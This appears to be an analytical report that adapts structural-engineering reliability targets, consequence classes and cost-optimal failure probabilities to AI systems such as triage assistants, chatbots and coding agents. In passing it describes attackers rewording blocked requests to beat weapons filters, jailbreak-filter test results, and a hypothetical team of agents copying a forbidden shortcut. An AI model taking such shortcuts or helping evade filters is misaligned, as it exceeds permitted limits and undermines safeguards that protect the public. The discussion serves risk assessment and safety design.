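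The triage assistant most resembles the beam. Let R be the time a patient can safely wait and S the time the patient actually waits. The system fails when R − S is below 0, and the size of the shortfall shows how severe the failure is, so waiting five minutes too long is less severe than waiting three hours too long. A hospital would still have trouble measuring R, because doctors often learn how urgent a case was only afterwards. It would also have to count harm to other patients, since ranking one person too high makes others wait longer.

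The chatbot is the hardest of the three. A developer can search its logs for dangerous advice, but usually can't tell who followed it or what happened next. If the developer sets a target for bad answers, it also needs to estimate how often a bad answer leads to an injury, which will differ between questions about film history and questions about chest pain.

For the coding agent, the limit state depends heavily on the surrounding system. If the company keeps good backups, it loses an hour's work from the same deletion instead of a year's records. JCSS similarly distinguishes redundant structures, in which one component can fail without directly bringing down the rest, from structures in which local failure quickly leads to collapse.

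The JCSS targets exclude failures caused by human error, but an AI developer could not do the same, because a nurse who checks the assistant's rankings is one of the system's safeguards. If the assistant makes a mistake and the nurse misses it, the patient is harmed and the system as a whole has failed.

The acceptable failure probability also depends on whether a failure gives warning. Jackson and colleagues point out that large language models, the kind of AI behind most chatbots, can fail in ways that hide the error. A confident, well-written answer with a fatal mistake in it is closer to a brittle failure, which comes without warning, than to a beam that sags first. By the logic of ASCE 7-22, a triage assistant that silently misranks patients would need a stricter target than one that flags doubtful cases and asks for a second opinion. Mechanical engineers use a related method, failure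 mode and effects analysis, in which they multiply scores for a failure's severity, its frequency and how hard it is to detect.

### Does the class belong to the model or the use?

The same general-purpose model can write birthday poems, rank emergency patients and change a bank's live database. These uses belong in different classes because their failures have different consequences. If a regulator assigned one class to the whole model, the standard would be too strict for writing poems or too lax for ranking patients.

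Structural engineers assign consequence classes to structures. The steel in them has only a grade, because the same steel can go into a barn or a hospital. By the same reasoning, they would classify the deployed AI system rather than the model. Jackson and colleagues likewise assess the whole system, including its tools and interface, because a model's capabilities lead to harm only in combination with its users and surroundings.

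Assigning a consequence class works well when somebody decides how the system will be used. A hospital that buys a triage assistant can place it in a class, and so can a company that gives a coding agent access to its database. The company might also grade the agent's permissions separately, as the revised EN 1990 does with frames and ceilings. It could then require less evidence before letting the agent read files than before letting it delete them.

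Users of a public chatbot, unlike visitors to a building, can change its use just by asking a question, without telling anyone. When someone asks whether a pain in the chest can wait until morning, the chatbot becomes a triage assistant for that conversation. The developer could classify the chatbot by its most dangerous foreseeable use, or try to detect such questions and handle them to a higher standard.

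Some harms don't depend on the use a model is approved for, so classifying uses doesn't address them. If a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, a criminal might get that help through a homework assistant as well as through a laboratory tool, or steal the model and run it without safeguards. It seems best to assign the class to the use wherever an identifiable organisation controls that use, and to grade the model separately for harms that no deployer can contain. EU law already makes roughly this division, with one set of duties for high-risk uses and another for general-purpose models with systemic risk.

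### Severity scales for AI

Lawmakers and developers who have put numbers on severity have mostly defined the top of the scale. According to Jackson and colleagues, California's SB 53 sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The statute also counts serious injuries toward the 50. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. The governor later negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's.

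| Source | Harm to people | Economic damage |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | more than 50 killed or seriously injured | over $1 billion |
| New York, bill of June 2025 | at least 100 killed or seriously injured | at least $1 billion |
| xAI, 2025 framework | more than 100 killed | over $1 billion |
| OpenAI, 2025 framework | thousands killed or gravely injured | hundreds of billions of dollars |

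OpenAI's threshold is much higher than the others. An AI-assisted attack that killed 500 people would count as catastrophic in California but fall short of what OpenAI calls severe. The thresholds also imply different exchange rates between lives and money. California's equates each person killed or seriously injured with about $20 million of damage. OpenAI's equates each with $100 million, if "thousands" means 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion. The stadium study used €2 million per death. The thresholds were not necessarily meant as exchange rates, but a company that relied on them alone would give deaths far more weight relative to property damage than the stadium study did.

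A bigger weakness is that these definitions don't grade failures that are less than catastrophic. A missed heart attack and a misspelled name both fall in that range, so none of the definitions separates them. Building codes make most of their distinctions in that lower range, among barns, offices and theatres, and most AI systems in daily use fall there too.

Jackson and colleagues describe a framework by Wisakanto and colleagues that adapts probabilistic risk assessment, the nuclear industry's method of tracing how accidents might unfold, to AI. Assessors examine an AI system's capabilities, knowledge, means of acting and areas of impact, and trace paths from each to possible harms. They then place the risks in bands, using standard descriptions of intensity, and record their assumptions. Bands suit the available evidence better than exact figures would, and they resemble consequence classes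 more closely than a single threshold does. But the bands combine severity with likelihood, and a consequence class has to keep severity separate so that a regulator can set an acceptable likelihood for each class.

Computer security specialists use a shared system, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, to score the severity of software flaws, and a version for AI now exists. The AI version may help with the coding agent, but it would help less with the chatbot, whose worst answers may involve no software flaw.

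### Frontier models and the ρ = 10 line

Applying ρ to AI gives odd results. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on a frontier model. An event that just reaches California's threshold of $1 billion in damage gives a ρ of 2, on the border between the classes for silos and office buildings. Now suppose a clinic spends $100,000 on a triage assistant and values a death at $2 million. One death gives a ρ of 21, far above the range for theatres and hospitals.

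The JCSS rule also requires the cost of failure to be large in absolute terms, which keeps the clinic out of the extreme category, but nothing in the rule corrects the frontier model's low score. The ratio ρ makes sense for a building because the thing someone pays for is also the thing that fails. A developer pays for a model once and then runs it in thousands of places, so ρ depends on whether one divides by the cost of the model or of a single installation. Grading AI failures by the harm itself, as EN 1990 does for buildings, avoids this problem.

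The worst outcomes still have a ρ above 10. Damage of $200 billion, the low end of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, puts ρ above 10 for any model that costs less than about $22 billion. The harm also has no obvious upper limit, since a pandemic that began with a model's help could reach anyone, while a building's failure endangers only the people in and around it.

A developer therefore can't take a target for frontier catastrophes from even the strictest row of the building tables. The committee asks instead for a full analysis, which needs probabilities, but Jackson and colleagues find that most work on catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative and offers few ways to estimate how likely a scenario is.

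One response is to rule out some outcomes altogether, as treaties ban biological and chemical weapons. Jackson and colleagues describe a proposal by Touzet and colleagues to combine firm guarantees against categorically unacceptable events with probability estimates for everything else. Regulators would then not have to name an acceptable chance of an engineered pandemic. But no developer can prove that the chance is zero, and someone would still have to decide how much evidence counts as a guarantee.

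Another response is to limit how far a failure can spread. In the stadium study, ρ could reach 29 if the whole roof fell, but was at most 8.5 if the collapse stopped at a quarter of the roof, which is within the table's range. A company can similarly limit the damage from a coding agent by giving it access to one service at a time and keeping backups out of its reach. Dangerous knowledge is harder to contain, because a developer can't take back working instructions for a weapon once a model has given them to someone. The safeguards therefore have to work before the answer leaves the system.

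## Reference periods and units of exposure

A failure probability is meaningful only for a stated period, which engineers call the reference period. A barn with a 1 in 1,000 chance of collapsing over the next 50 years comes close to the EN 1990 target for farm buildings. If it had the same chance of collapsing every day, it would more likely than not collapse within two years.

The Eurocode's two targets for an ordinary building, β = 4.7 over one year and 3.8 over 50 years, match if each year is independent of the others. Let P₁ be the probability of failure in one year. The building then survives n years with probability (1 − P₁)ⁿ, so the probability that it fails at some point is

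Pₙ = 1 − (1 − P₁)ⁿ

An annual β of 4.7 corresponds to a P₁ of 1.3 × 10⁻⁶. Over 50 years the formula gives 6.5 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1 in 15,000, while the target of β = 3.8 corresponds to about 1 in 14,000. For probabilities this small, the formula's result is approximately P₁ multiplied by the number of years.

### When a weakness persists

Multiplying an annual failure probability by 50 treats each year as independent. Wind is roughly independent from year to year, but de Vries, Steenbergen and Maljaars (2023) point out in *Annual reliability requirements for bridges and viaducts* that the structure's strength is not. The steel and concrete are the same each year, so if they are weaker than the engineer thought, they are weaker in every year.

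Suppose that 1 building in 100,000 contains bad concrete and has a 13% chance of collapsing each year, while the others never collapse. A new building picked at random has a 1.3 in a million chance of collapsing in its first year, as before. Over 50 years nearly all the bad buildings collapse, so the 50-year probability is about 10 in a million instead of 65. The annual risk drops over time because a building that has survived is less likely to contain bad concrete.

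The same error occurs when converting from 50 years to one. If a code writer held the 50-year probability at 65 in a million, more buildings could contain bad concrete, and the first-year probability would be about 8.5 in a million, more than six times the figure that independence implies. Holicky, Diamantidis and Sykora (2015), in *Determination of target safety for structures*, therefore call the conversion between periods "indeterminate". The 50-year probability can't be calculated from the annual one without also knowing how much of the uncertainty carries over from year to year.

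Köhler (2020), in *Reliability requirements for structural engineering decision making*, calculates the correlation between years by adding up the squares of α for the variables that stay constant from year to year. For the 6 m beam at the start of this report, strength and self-weight contribute 37.9 of the total variance of 73.9, so the correlation is 0.51. Köhler's rule of thumb is that engineers can ignore dependence below 0.5. Dependence also makes little difference for the beam, whose 50-year failure probability is about 1 in 1,800 with it and 1 in 1,500 without it. If the constant variables made up 90% of the variance and the annual β stayed at 4.2, the 50-year probability would be only about 1 in 7,000.

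*Target Reliability Levels in Eurocodes and ISO Standards* (Holický, Marková and Sýkora, 2015) offers a simpler correction, replacing n in the formula with n/k, where k is the number of years treated as a single draw. The table starts from an annual β of 4.7.

| k | Typical case | Pf over 50 years | β over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | wind, snow or traffic governs | 65 in a million | 3.8 |
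| 10 years | an office where long-staying loads, such as furniture, govern | 6.5 in a million | 4.4 |
| 50 years | masonry and foundations | 1.3 in a million | 4.7 |

The same annual target can therefore correspond to 50-year probabilities that differ by a factor of 50.

### Two annual targets for an ordinary building

The JCSS model code sets an annual target of β = 4.2 for an ordinary building, which is a failure probability of 13 in a million. The Eurocode's annual target is β = 4.7, or 1.3 in a million. The two targets seem to differ by a factor of ten for the same kind of office block.

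Part of the gap comes from the conversion. De Vries and colleagues modelled a bridge with a 50 m span and set its strength so that β was exactly 3.8 over 50 years. When self-weight made up 70% of the load, as in a typical concrete bridge, the lowest annual β was 4.3, in the first year. With self-weight at 30%, as in a steel bridge, it was 4.6. So the Eurocode's 50-year target allows an annual failure probability of about 8.5 in a million for the concrete bridge and 2.1 in a million for the steel one. The JCSS figure is about one and a half times the probability for the concrete bridge and six times that for the steel one.

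The two targets also have different origins. The JCSS values come from weighing costs, using the engineer Rüdiger Rackwitz's assumption that owners always replace a failed structure with an identical one. In their stadium study, Holicky and colleagues find this reasonable for some houses, bridges and tunnels, but not for structures such as power stations, whose purpose keeps changing. The assumption probably explains little of the gap between the targets, because at the 3% discount rate they use, a loss 50 years away counts for less than a quarter of its cost today. Köhler could find no document that derives or justifies the Eurocode's 4.7, which comes from König and Hosser.

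Ordinary designs don't seem to reach the Eurocode's annual target either. Köhler calculated the reliability of generic steel, concrete and timber designs that use the code's partial factors, and found that their annual β was systematically below the code's annual values. *Lifetime and annual structural reliability implicitly required by the Eurocodes* (2025) covers a much larger set of designs. On average they exceed the lifetime target, although a fair number fall short. The study also finds the annual requirement conservative. It is more likely that 4.7 is a poor conversion of the lifetime target of 3.8 than that Eurocode buildings are ten times safer than the JCSS asks.

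### Short-lived and existing structures

A reference period differs from a design working life, which is how long the owner expects to use a structure without major repairs. EN 1990 lists working lives from 10 to 100 years but gives target values of β only for reference periods of one year and 50 years. Holický (2017) notes in *Reliability Required for Heritage Structures* that it is unclear which β an engineer should use for a working life of 10 years, and that codes give almost no guidance on temporary structures.

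If the engineer keeps the lifetime failure probability at 72 in a million, a 10-year building may have an annual probability of 7.2 in a million, five times that of a 50-year building. If the engineer keeps the annual probability the same instead, the 10-year building has to be as strong as a permanent one, although there are fewer years in which to recover the cost of the extra material. For this economic reason, JCSS lets β drop by half a class or a whole class for buildings meant to last less than about 10 years.

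Faber (2023), in *Formal Criteria Derived from Bayesian Decision Analysis*, takes the opposite view, that "there are no temporary activities". Five successive 10-year buildings expose people on the site for 50 years, and if each just meets the lifetime target, the probability that at least one collapses is about 360 in a million. Faber has the better argument for risk to life, since the people inside gain nothing from the owner's plan to demolish the building early.

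Strengthening an existing bridge costs far more than designing a new one to be stronger, so codes usually accept a lower β for existing structures. The second-generation Eurocodes cover these structures in a separate part, EN 1990-2, and slides from a June 2025 workshop on the new codes list the reliability level among that part's topics. The Dutch standard NEN 8700 already sets lower targets over 15 years, which are hard to compare with a target over 50 years. De Vries and colleagues propose replacing all these targets with annual values.

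| Ordinary structure | Present β | Proposed annual β | Annual Pf |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 3.8 over 50 years | 4.3 | 1 in 117,000 |
| Renovated | 3.3 over 15 years | 3.7 | 1 in 9,300 |
| Lowest level allowed in use | 2.5 over 15 years | 3.4 | 1 in 3,000 |

When both limits are converted to annual risk, the Dutch standard allows roughly forty times as much in an old structure as in a new one.

An annual limit also has to hold in every year. Steel bridges accumulate fatigue damage, so a bridge can meet a 50-year target on the total even if it is very safe for 40 years and dangerous for the last ten. In *Target reliability of new and existing structures*, Steenbergen, Rózsás and Vrouwenvelder likewise propose annual failure rates for new, existing and deteriorating structures, whatever their design life. Switching to annual targets would hardly affect everyday design. In a typical case calculated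 by de Vries and colleagues, the factor on variable load fell from 1.59 to 1.49 and the factor on strength rose from 1.21 to 1.25, because the most likely combination of load and strength at failure barely changed.

### Flight-hours, reactor-years and demands

Annual failure probabilities suit buildings because a building is always there. Other industries count failures per kilometre travelled or per hour worked, and Faber lists this difference in units among the inconsistencies in how societies regulate risk to life. The unit can change which activity looks more dangerous. Older estimates put the risk of death at about 1.2 in a million per hour of air travel and 0.7 in a million per hour in a car. But if a typical person spends 20 hours a year in the air and 300 in a car, their annual risk of death is almost nine times as high from car travel as from air travel.

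In aviation, the limit of one in a billion per flight-hour applies to each kind of catastrophic system failure, not to the whole aircraft. Regulators started from about one serious accident per million flight-hours, attributed a tenth of those to failing systems, and divided that tenth among roughly 100 possible catastrophic failures. An airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year is therefore allowed a yearly probability of 3 in a million for each kind of failure, and 3 in 10,000 for all 100 together. Anyone who uses the one-in-a-billion figure for AI would also have to decide how many kinds of failure to divide the total allowance among.

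Nuclear regulators measure accident risk per reactor-year, which is one reactor running for one year. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for damage to the core. If 400 reactors each just met it, the world could expect one such accident every 25 years. The public can't judge the total risk from the limit on one reactor without also knowing how many reactors there are.

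IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, uses two units of failure. It uses failures per demand for safety functions that are needed no more than once a year, such as a valve that shuts in an emergency when pressure rises too high. It uses dangerous failures per hour for functions that work continuously or are needed more than once a year. The standard grades both kinds of function by safety integrity level (SIL).

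| Level | Failures per demand, rare use | Dangerous failures per hour, frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ |

The columns differ by a factor of 10,000, which is close to the number of hours in a year.

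A hospital buying a triage assistant that ranks 200 patients a day could accept far too many errors if it read the wrong column. Under the per-demand column, the assistant could misrank 1 patient in 10 and still be at the limit of SIL 1, which would harm up to 20 people a day. Because the hospital uses it constantly, the hourly column applies, and SIL 1 requires fewer than about 1 dangerous error in 830,000 patients. The standard also sets requirements for how engineers develop the system, so meeting the number alone would not qualify the assistant for SIL 1.

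A filter that blocks requests for help with weapons looks more like the valve, since it matters only when someone makes a dangerous request. But the per-demand figure relies on demands arriving from outside at some natural rate, and an attacker can reword a blocked request and try again as often as the developer's system allows. For misuse, a better unit is one determined attacker with a stated amount of time and number of attempts.

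### A billion requests a day

If a public chatbot seriously injures someone through bad advice once in every billion requests, its β on the reliability scale is about 6.0, higher than any value in the building tables. At a billion requests a day, that rate means one injury a day, or 365 a year.

Now suppose that 100 million people each make 10 requests a day, and that one customer is a hospital whose staff make 2,000. If all requests are equally risky, the same failure rate looks like this:

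| Unit | Requests in a year | Expected serious failures in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One user | 3,650 | 1 in 274,000 |
| One hospital | 730,000 | 1 in 1,370 |
| The whole model | 365 billion | 365 |

A developer could truthfully quote any of these figures. To limit the whole model to one expected injury a year, it would need a rate of 1 in 365 billion requests. To make the chance of any injury in a year match the Eurocode's annual target for one office block, it would need a rate of about 4 in a billion billion requests, which nobody could establish by testing.

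That last comparison sets too strict a standard for the chatbot, because the Eurocode limits the risk from each building, not the risk that at least one office block somewhere in Europe will collapse. The nearest equivalent to a building is a deployment, meaning one organisation's use of the system for a stated purpose. A hospital can compare the risk per deployment-year with that of its other equipment, and it decides whether to keep the system switched on.

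For a public chatbot, the risk per user-year is more informative because it is the risk a person takes on by using the chatbot for a year. It also includes harm that builds up over many conversations, such as growing dependence on the chatbot, where no single answer counts as a failure. An average over all users would still hide the risk to people who talk to it for hours a day, so a developer should also set a limit for heavy users.

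Failure rates per request are useful for comparing two versions of a system or spotting a fault after an update. They work poorly for coding agents, because a request may be anything from a short question to a job that runs overnight. Hours of operation are a better measure for these agents, and some targets for automated vehicles also use them.

For harms to people who never used the system, such as deaths in an AI-assisted biological attack, the limit should apply to the total risk per model-year, because answering more harmless requests doesn't make these people safer. A regulator would also have to add up the risk across models. If ten developers each hold the annual chance of a catastrophe to 1 in 10,000, the public faces a combined annual chance of about 1 in 1,000.

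### Fifty years of models that last months

Developers often replace a model within months, so a 50-year failure probability for one model would mostly cover years when it is no longer in use. A target per model lets risk add up as models are replaced, a weakness that Faber also sees in targets for temporary buildings. If a developer accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per model and releases a new one every four months, it will release 150 models in 50 years, with a total chance of catastrophe of about 1.5%.

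Frequent replacement also discards the evidence that survival provides. In the bad concrete example, the 50-year probability was 10 in a million because the flawed buildings failed early. If the owner rebuilt every year, with a fresh chance of bad concrete each time, the 50-year probability would rise back to 65 in a million. Replacing an AI model similarly brings a fresh chance of faults. The new model may fix its predecessor's faults, but years of safe use of the old model are weaker evidence about the new one. If the developer reuses the same data and training methods, some weaknesses will persist, and neither the independent calculation nor the fully dependent one will be right.

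A better approach is to set an annual limit for the whole service, through all its changes of model, and to require the service to meet it every year. A regulator could still ask what the annual figure would add up to if the industry kept going for 50 years. But nobody can calculate that total in advance the way engineers do for snow loads. Attackers learn, models gain new abilities and people give them more access, so the risk may rise from year to year, as it does in a bridge with fatigue damage.

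If a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) are public, copies remain in use after the developer stops offering it. Its reference period therefore ends only when people stop running it, and nobody can count the requests that the copies answer.

### Copies that fail together

Buildings mostly fail one at a time, but an earthquake or a bad material can make many fail together. In 2023 the British government told more than 100 schools in England to close buildings made with a lightweight concrete that could collapse without warning. When one shared fault or event makes many systems fail at once, engineers call it common-cause failure. It can happen much more easily with AI systems, because thousands of deployments can run identical copies of one model.

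If 10,000 hospitals each use an AI assistant that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious failure in a year, the expected number of failures is one a year. How the failures are related doesn't change that number, but it does change the chance of a disaster.

| How the assistants fail | Expected failures a year | Chance of a year with none | Chance of 10 or more in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1 | 37% | 1 in 9 million |
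| One-tenth of the risk is shared by all | 1 | 41% | 1 in 100,000 |
| All of the risk is shared | 1 | 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 |

In the last two rows, "10 or more" nearly always means all 10,000. Hospitals might cope with one failed assistant by sending patients to a nearby hospital, but they can't do that when every assistant fails at once. A target for each deployment, however strict, doesn't control whether failures happen together. The fully shared fleet also has the best record, with no failures in almost every year, so a regulator who watched it for a decade would learn very little about the risk.

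Shared causes of failure also make backups less effective. If two assistants check each other and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, both fail together 1 time in 100 million when their failures are independent. If a tenth of each assistant's risk comes from causes that affect both at once, they fail together about 1 time in 100,000, a thousand times as often. Reducing the other nine-tenths of the risk would barely change that rate.

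Copies of a model don't behave identically, because they have different instructions, tools and users, and because most chatbots choose their words partly at random. A shared weakness usually needs a trigger to cause failures, such as a faulty update that reaches every hospital overnight or an attack that someone posts online. A developer can reduce the risk of copies failing together by sending updates to a few customers first, and hospitals can keep a way of working without the assistant.

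Buying the second assistant from another company helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among three wrong options. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but the more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. The 60% figure applies only to questions that both models got wrong, so it can't be used directly as the shared part in the table. It still means that agreement between two models is weaker confirmation for a hospital than it would be if their errors were independent.

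AI agents that work in teams could also pass failures on to one another. Suppose each of 256 agents, working alone, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking a forbidden shortcut during a project. A developer who tested one agent and multiplied by 256 would expect about one shortcut in every four projects. But if all the agents copy the first shortcut they see, all 256 will take it in 23% of projects, an average of about 58 shortcuts per project.

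When agents work together, one agent's failure can lead to others. The closest parallel in structural engineering is a collapse in which one failed column overloads the next. The developer should therefore measure failures per team and per project, and test the agents with the same view of each other's work that they would have in use.

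## The cost of safety and the economically best failure probability

An engineer can nearly always make a structure safer by adding material. But the safer the structure gets, the smaller the expected loss left to prevent, and beyond some point adding material costs more than the expected loss it prevents. The approach behind the JCSS targets sets the economically best failure probability at that point.

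### Where extra safety stops paying

Let P be the yearly failure probability, C the cost of building, and H the total loss from one failure, including the cost of rebuilding. The expected loss is P × H a year. A loss in the distant future counts for less than one today, so economists discount it at an interest rate, γ. At 3%, a loss of €1 every year forever is worth €1 / 0.03, or about €33, today. The total expected cost is therefore

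C + P × H / γ

A safer design raises the cost C and lowers the failure probability P. The sum of C and the expected loss from failure is smallest where a little more safety costs as much as the expected loss it prevents.

Bushinskaya and Timashev (2023), in *Reliability Based Design of Civil and Industrial Engineering Structures*, set out the fuller version that Rackwitz developed. Owners also replace buildings that have become obsolete, at a rate ω that engineers usually put at 2% a year, or once every 50 years on average. Each replacement costs C again:

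C + C × ω / γ + P × H / γ

Rackwitz assumes that owners rebuild immediately, that each new building is as likely to fail as the last, and that failure and obsolescence happen independently. The calculation leaves out ageing and maintenance. These assumptions suit a building code better than a single building, because a code governs a long series of buildings, and even a replacement with a different design will follow similar rules.

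The best P depends on how fast C rises as P falls. Suppose, for simplicity, that every tenfold cut in P adds the same amount, C₁, to the cost of building. Lowering P by a small amount d then costs C₁ × d / (P ln 10) now, and ω/γ times as much again in later replacements. It saves d × H / γ in expected losses. The costs and savings are equal when

P = C₁ (γ + ω) / (H ln 10)

where ln 10 is about 2.3. The product C₁ (γ + ω) is the yearly cost of one tenfold cut, counting both interest and replacements.

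Suppose that cutting a hypothetical building's failure probability tenfold costs 1% of the building's price, γ + ω is 5%, and a failure costs five times as much as the building. The best P is then 0.01 × 0.05 / (5 × 2.3), or about 4 × 10⁻⁵ a year (1 in 23,000, a β of 3.9). It would halve if the loss from failure doubled, and double if the tenfold cut cost twice as much.

Making the target too lax costs more than making it too strict by the same factor. At 3% interest, a target ten times too strict would waste about 1% of the building's price, while one ten times too lax would cost nearly 5%, mostly in expected losses. A code writer who is unsure of the costs should therefore lean towards the stricter target.

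The formula also assumes that the yearly risk stays constant. *Risk-based target reliability indices for quay walls* (Roubos, Steenbergen and colleagues, 2018) examines harbour walls, whose safety depends mostly on soil that hardly changes from year to year. A wall on bad soil tends to fail early, so the timing of losses differs from an office block's, and so does the best target. Dams are a more extreme case, because many dam failures happen when the reservoir is first filled. If all the risk to the invented building came in its first year, the best failure probability for that year would be about 1 in 1,150, twenty times the figure for constant risk.

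### Nine targets

JCSS combines three classes of consequences with three classes of cost. The table gives its targets for one year, which JCSS calls tentative.

| Relative cost of safety | Minor consequences | Moderate consequences | Large consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | β = 3.1 (Pf ≈ 10⁻³) | β = 3.3 (5 × 10⁻⁴) | β = 3.7 (10⁻⁴) |
| Normal | β = 3.7 (10⁻⁴) | β = 4.2 (10⁻⁵) | β = 4.4 (5 × 10⁻⁶) |
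| Small | β = 4.2 (10⁻⁵) | β = 4.4 (5 × 10⁻⁶) | β = 4.7 (10⁻⁶) |

The middle cell, β = 4.2, applies to the most common design situation. ISO 2394 has the same nine values, but Bushinskaya and Timashev report that the standard defines its consequence classes partly by expected deaths, with limits of 5, 50 and 500.

The cost classes depend on how much it costs to raise the safety factor, which here means average strength divided by average load. Raising it by one costs 1–10% of the structure's fixed cost in the "large" class, 0.1–1% in the "normal" class and 0.01–0.1% in the "small" class. Safety therefore costs about a hundred times as much in the top row as in the bottom row, and the accepted failure probability is also a hundred times as high in every column, as the formula predicts. This agreement is weaker evidence for the formula than it looks, because researchers chose the class boundaries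 by comparing calculated optima with the JCSS targets.

Each cell covers a wide range. Rackwitz assumed that load and strength each vary by about 30%. Under that assumption, cutting the failure probability from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ requires raising the safety factor by about 1.2. For the middle cell, the formula then gives a best P of 5 to 130 in a million, depending on where a structure falls within its classes. The JCSS target of 13 in a million is within that range, but for a particular structure it could be up to ten times too strict or about two and a half times too lenient.

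Large uncertainty loosens the target because it makes safety more expensive. If load and strength each vary by only 10%, the same tenfold cut in failure probability takes an increase of 0.14 in the safety factor, about a ninth of what it takes when uncertainty is large. JCSS therefore accepts a lower reliability for earthquakes, where the variation often exceeds 40%, and recommends a higher one where the variation is below 10%. The cost of safety also explains the looser targets for existing structures. For lasting serviceability damage, where no lives are at risk, JCSS varies the target only by cost, from a yearly probability of 1 in 10 where prevention is expensive to 1 in 100 where it is cheap.

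The cost of safety also depends on what the engineer changes. *Effect of Decision Parameter Efficiency on Target Reliability* (Way, de Koker and Viljoen, 2022) compares adding steel to a concrete beam with widening a concrete column that might buckle. The beam's strength rises in proportion to the steel, while the column's rises with the fourth power of its diameter. The best β was about 0.6 higher for the column, which at these levels makes the failure probability roughly a tenth as high. Part of this gap arises because the paper assigns the same cost to a given percentage increase in width as in steel, although a column 10% wider needs 21% more concrete.

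de Koker and Elvin (2018), in *Risk-based member reliability in structural design*, let the cost of each part follow the volume of material instead. They found that the way cost rises with strength matters much less than the ratio between the liability for a part's failure and the part's price. In their three-storey building, the collapse of a ground-floor column would bring a liability of 30 million rand, against 10 million for one floor slab, because the column supports everything above it. If a design is less safe than the optimum, they recommend strengthening the parts with the highest ratio first. A company with a coding agent could use the same rule and start by protecting its backups, which are cheap to isolate and expensive to lose.

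### What the stadium roof cost to make safer

The stadium roof described earlier shows how cheap structural safety can be. Forty steel beams hold up the €1 million roof. Holicky and colleagues estimate that doubling the beams' strength would cost about €20,000. On their curve for a typical structural member, 6–7% more strength cuts the failure probability tenfold. At that rate, the extra strength would cost about €1,300 for the whole roof, or 0.13% of its price.

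The simple formula gives a best yearly β of 4.2 to 4.5 with these figures, 3% interest, 2% obsolescence and a loss of two to nine times the roof's price. Holicky and colleagues found 4.3 to 4.6 by adding up discounted losses over a 50-year working life.

The best failure probability P depended most on the cost of safety and the consequences of failure. For a typical member, varying the cost a hundredfold and the loss tenfold gave best 50-year β values from 2.5 to 4.5, or failure probabilities from 1 in 160 to 1 in 290,000. The discount rate and the working life had little effect. In the formula, for example, lowering the discount rate γ from 3% to 2% reduces the best P by only a fifth.

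EN 1990 would require a yearly β of 5.2 if the roof belonged to the high consequence class. Holicky and colleagues attribute the difference to the stadium being mostly empty when snow falls. The simple formula would give 5.2 as the best value only if a collapse cost about €280 million. At the value they place on deaths and injuries, that would mean around 70 deaths. A roof falling on a full stand could kill that many people, but their average for a winter collapse is far lower.

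### The same formula for an AI service

For a building, C₁ is a single payment for safety that lasts for decades. An AI developer may have to pay it again for every new model. If the developer releases three models a year and spends $3.3 million on each to cut failures tenfold, ω is 3 and the cost is about $10 million a year, to which interest adds almost nothing. The best P is then $10 million / (H ln 10).

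| Loss from one failure | Best yearly Pf | About one in |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 4 × 10⁻³ | 230 |
| $100 billion | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 23,000 |
| $10 trillion | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.3 million |

Although the $10 million figure is invented, the table shows that the method leaves the same expected loss in every row, about $4.3 million a year. A loss 10,000 times as large justifies a failure probability 10,000 times as small, but no smaller.

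The first row may also seem lax. A $1 billion loss is roughly the threshold in California's definition of catastrophic risk. If ten developers each accepted a 1 in 230 chance of such a loss every year, one would happen about every 23 years. The calculation shows only that preventing more of these losses would cost more than the losses themselves, not that the public would accept them.

The best failure probability also depends on who bears the loss. A developer that could pay at most $1 billion in damages before going bankrupt would be best off choosing the probability in the first row, even if a failure cost the world $10 trillion. That probability would be 10,000 times higher than is best for society. Regulators would have to base the acceptable probability on the loss to society, or make developers pay more of that loss through insurance or taxes.

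### What AI safeguards cost

Nobody has published an estimate of what it would cost to cut the harm that AI systems cause tenfold. The best figures are for filters against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to give help its developer has forbidden. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes several versions of a filter that screens conversations for help with dangerous weapons.

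| Filter | Protection in tests | Price |
|---|---|---|
| First version | jailbreak success fell from 86% to 4.4% | 23.7% more computing; 0.38% more refusals of harmless requests |
| One that reads questions and answers together | successful attempts fell by more than half again | 50% more computing |
| Two-stage version | one serious weakness found in 198,000 attempts | about 1% more computing; refusals of 0.05% of harmless requests |

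The drop from 86% to 4.4% is about 1.3 tenfold cuts, so the first filter cost roughly 18% of the computing bill per tenfold cut. The next improvement cost far more and reduced failures far less, which contradicts the assumption that every tenfold cut has the same price. A two-stage filter then made the protection cheap again. It starts with a simple check that reuses calculations the model has already made, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a larger filter. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) reports that its techniques cut computing costs fortyfold compared with the filter that reads both sides. In earlier work on the same idea, Anthropic estimated that using a separate small model as a filter would add about 25% to the cost of running the main one.

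So the price of AI safety can fall by a factor of ten or more in about a year, while the cost of steel in a beam stays fairly stable. Under the formula, the target should tighten just as fast. A target calculated from the price of the first filter would have been more than ten times too lax by the time the two-stage filter was available. A regulator would need to recalculate the target often, or require developers to adopt any safeguard that costs less than the loss it prevents.

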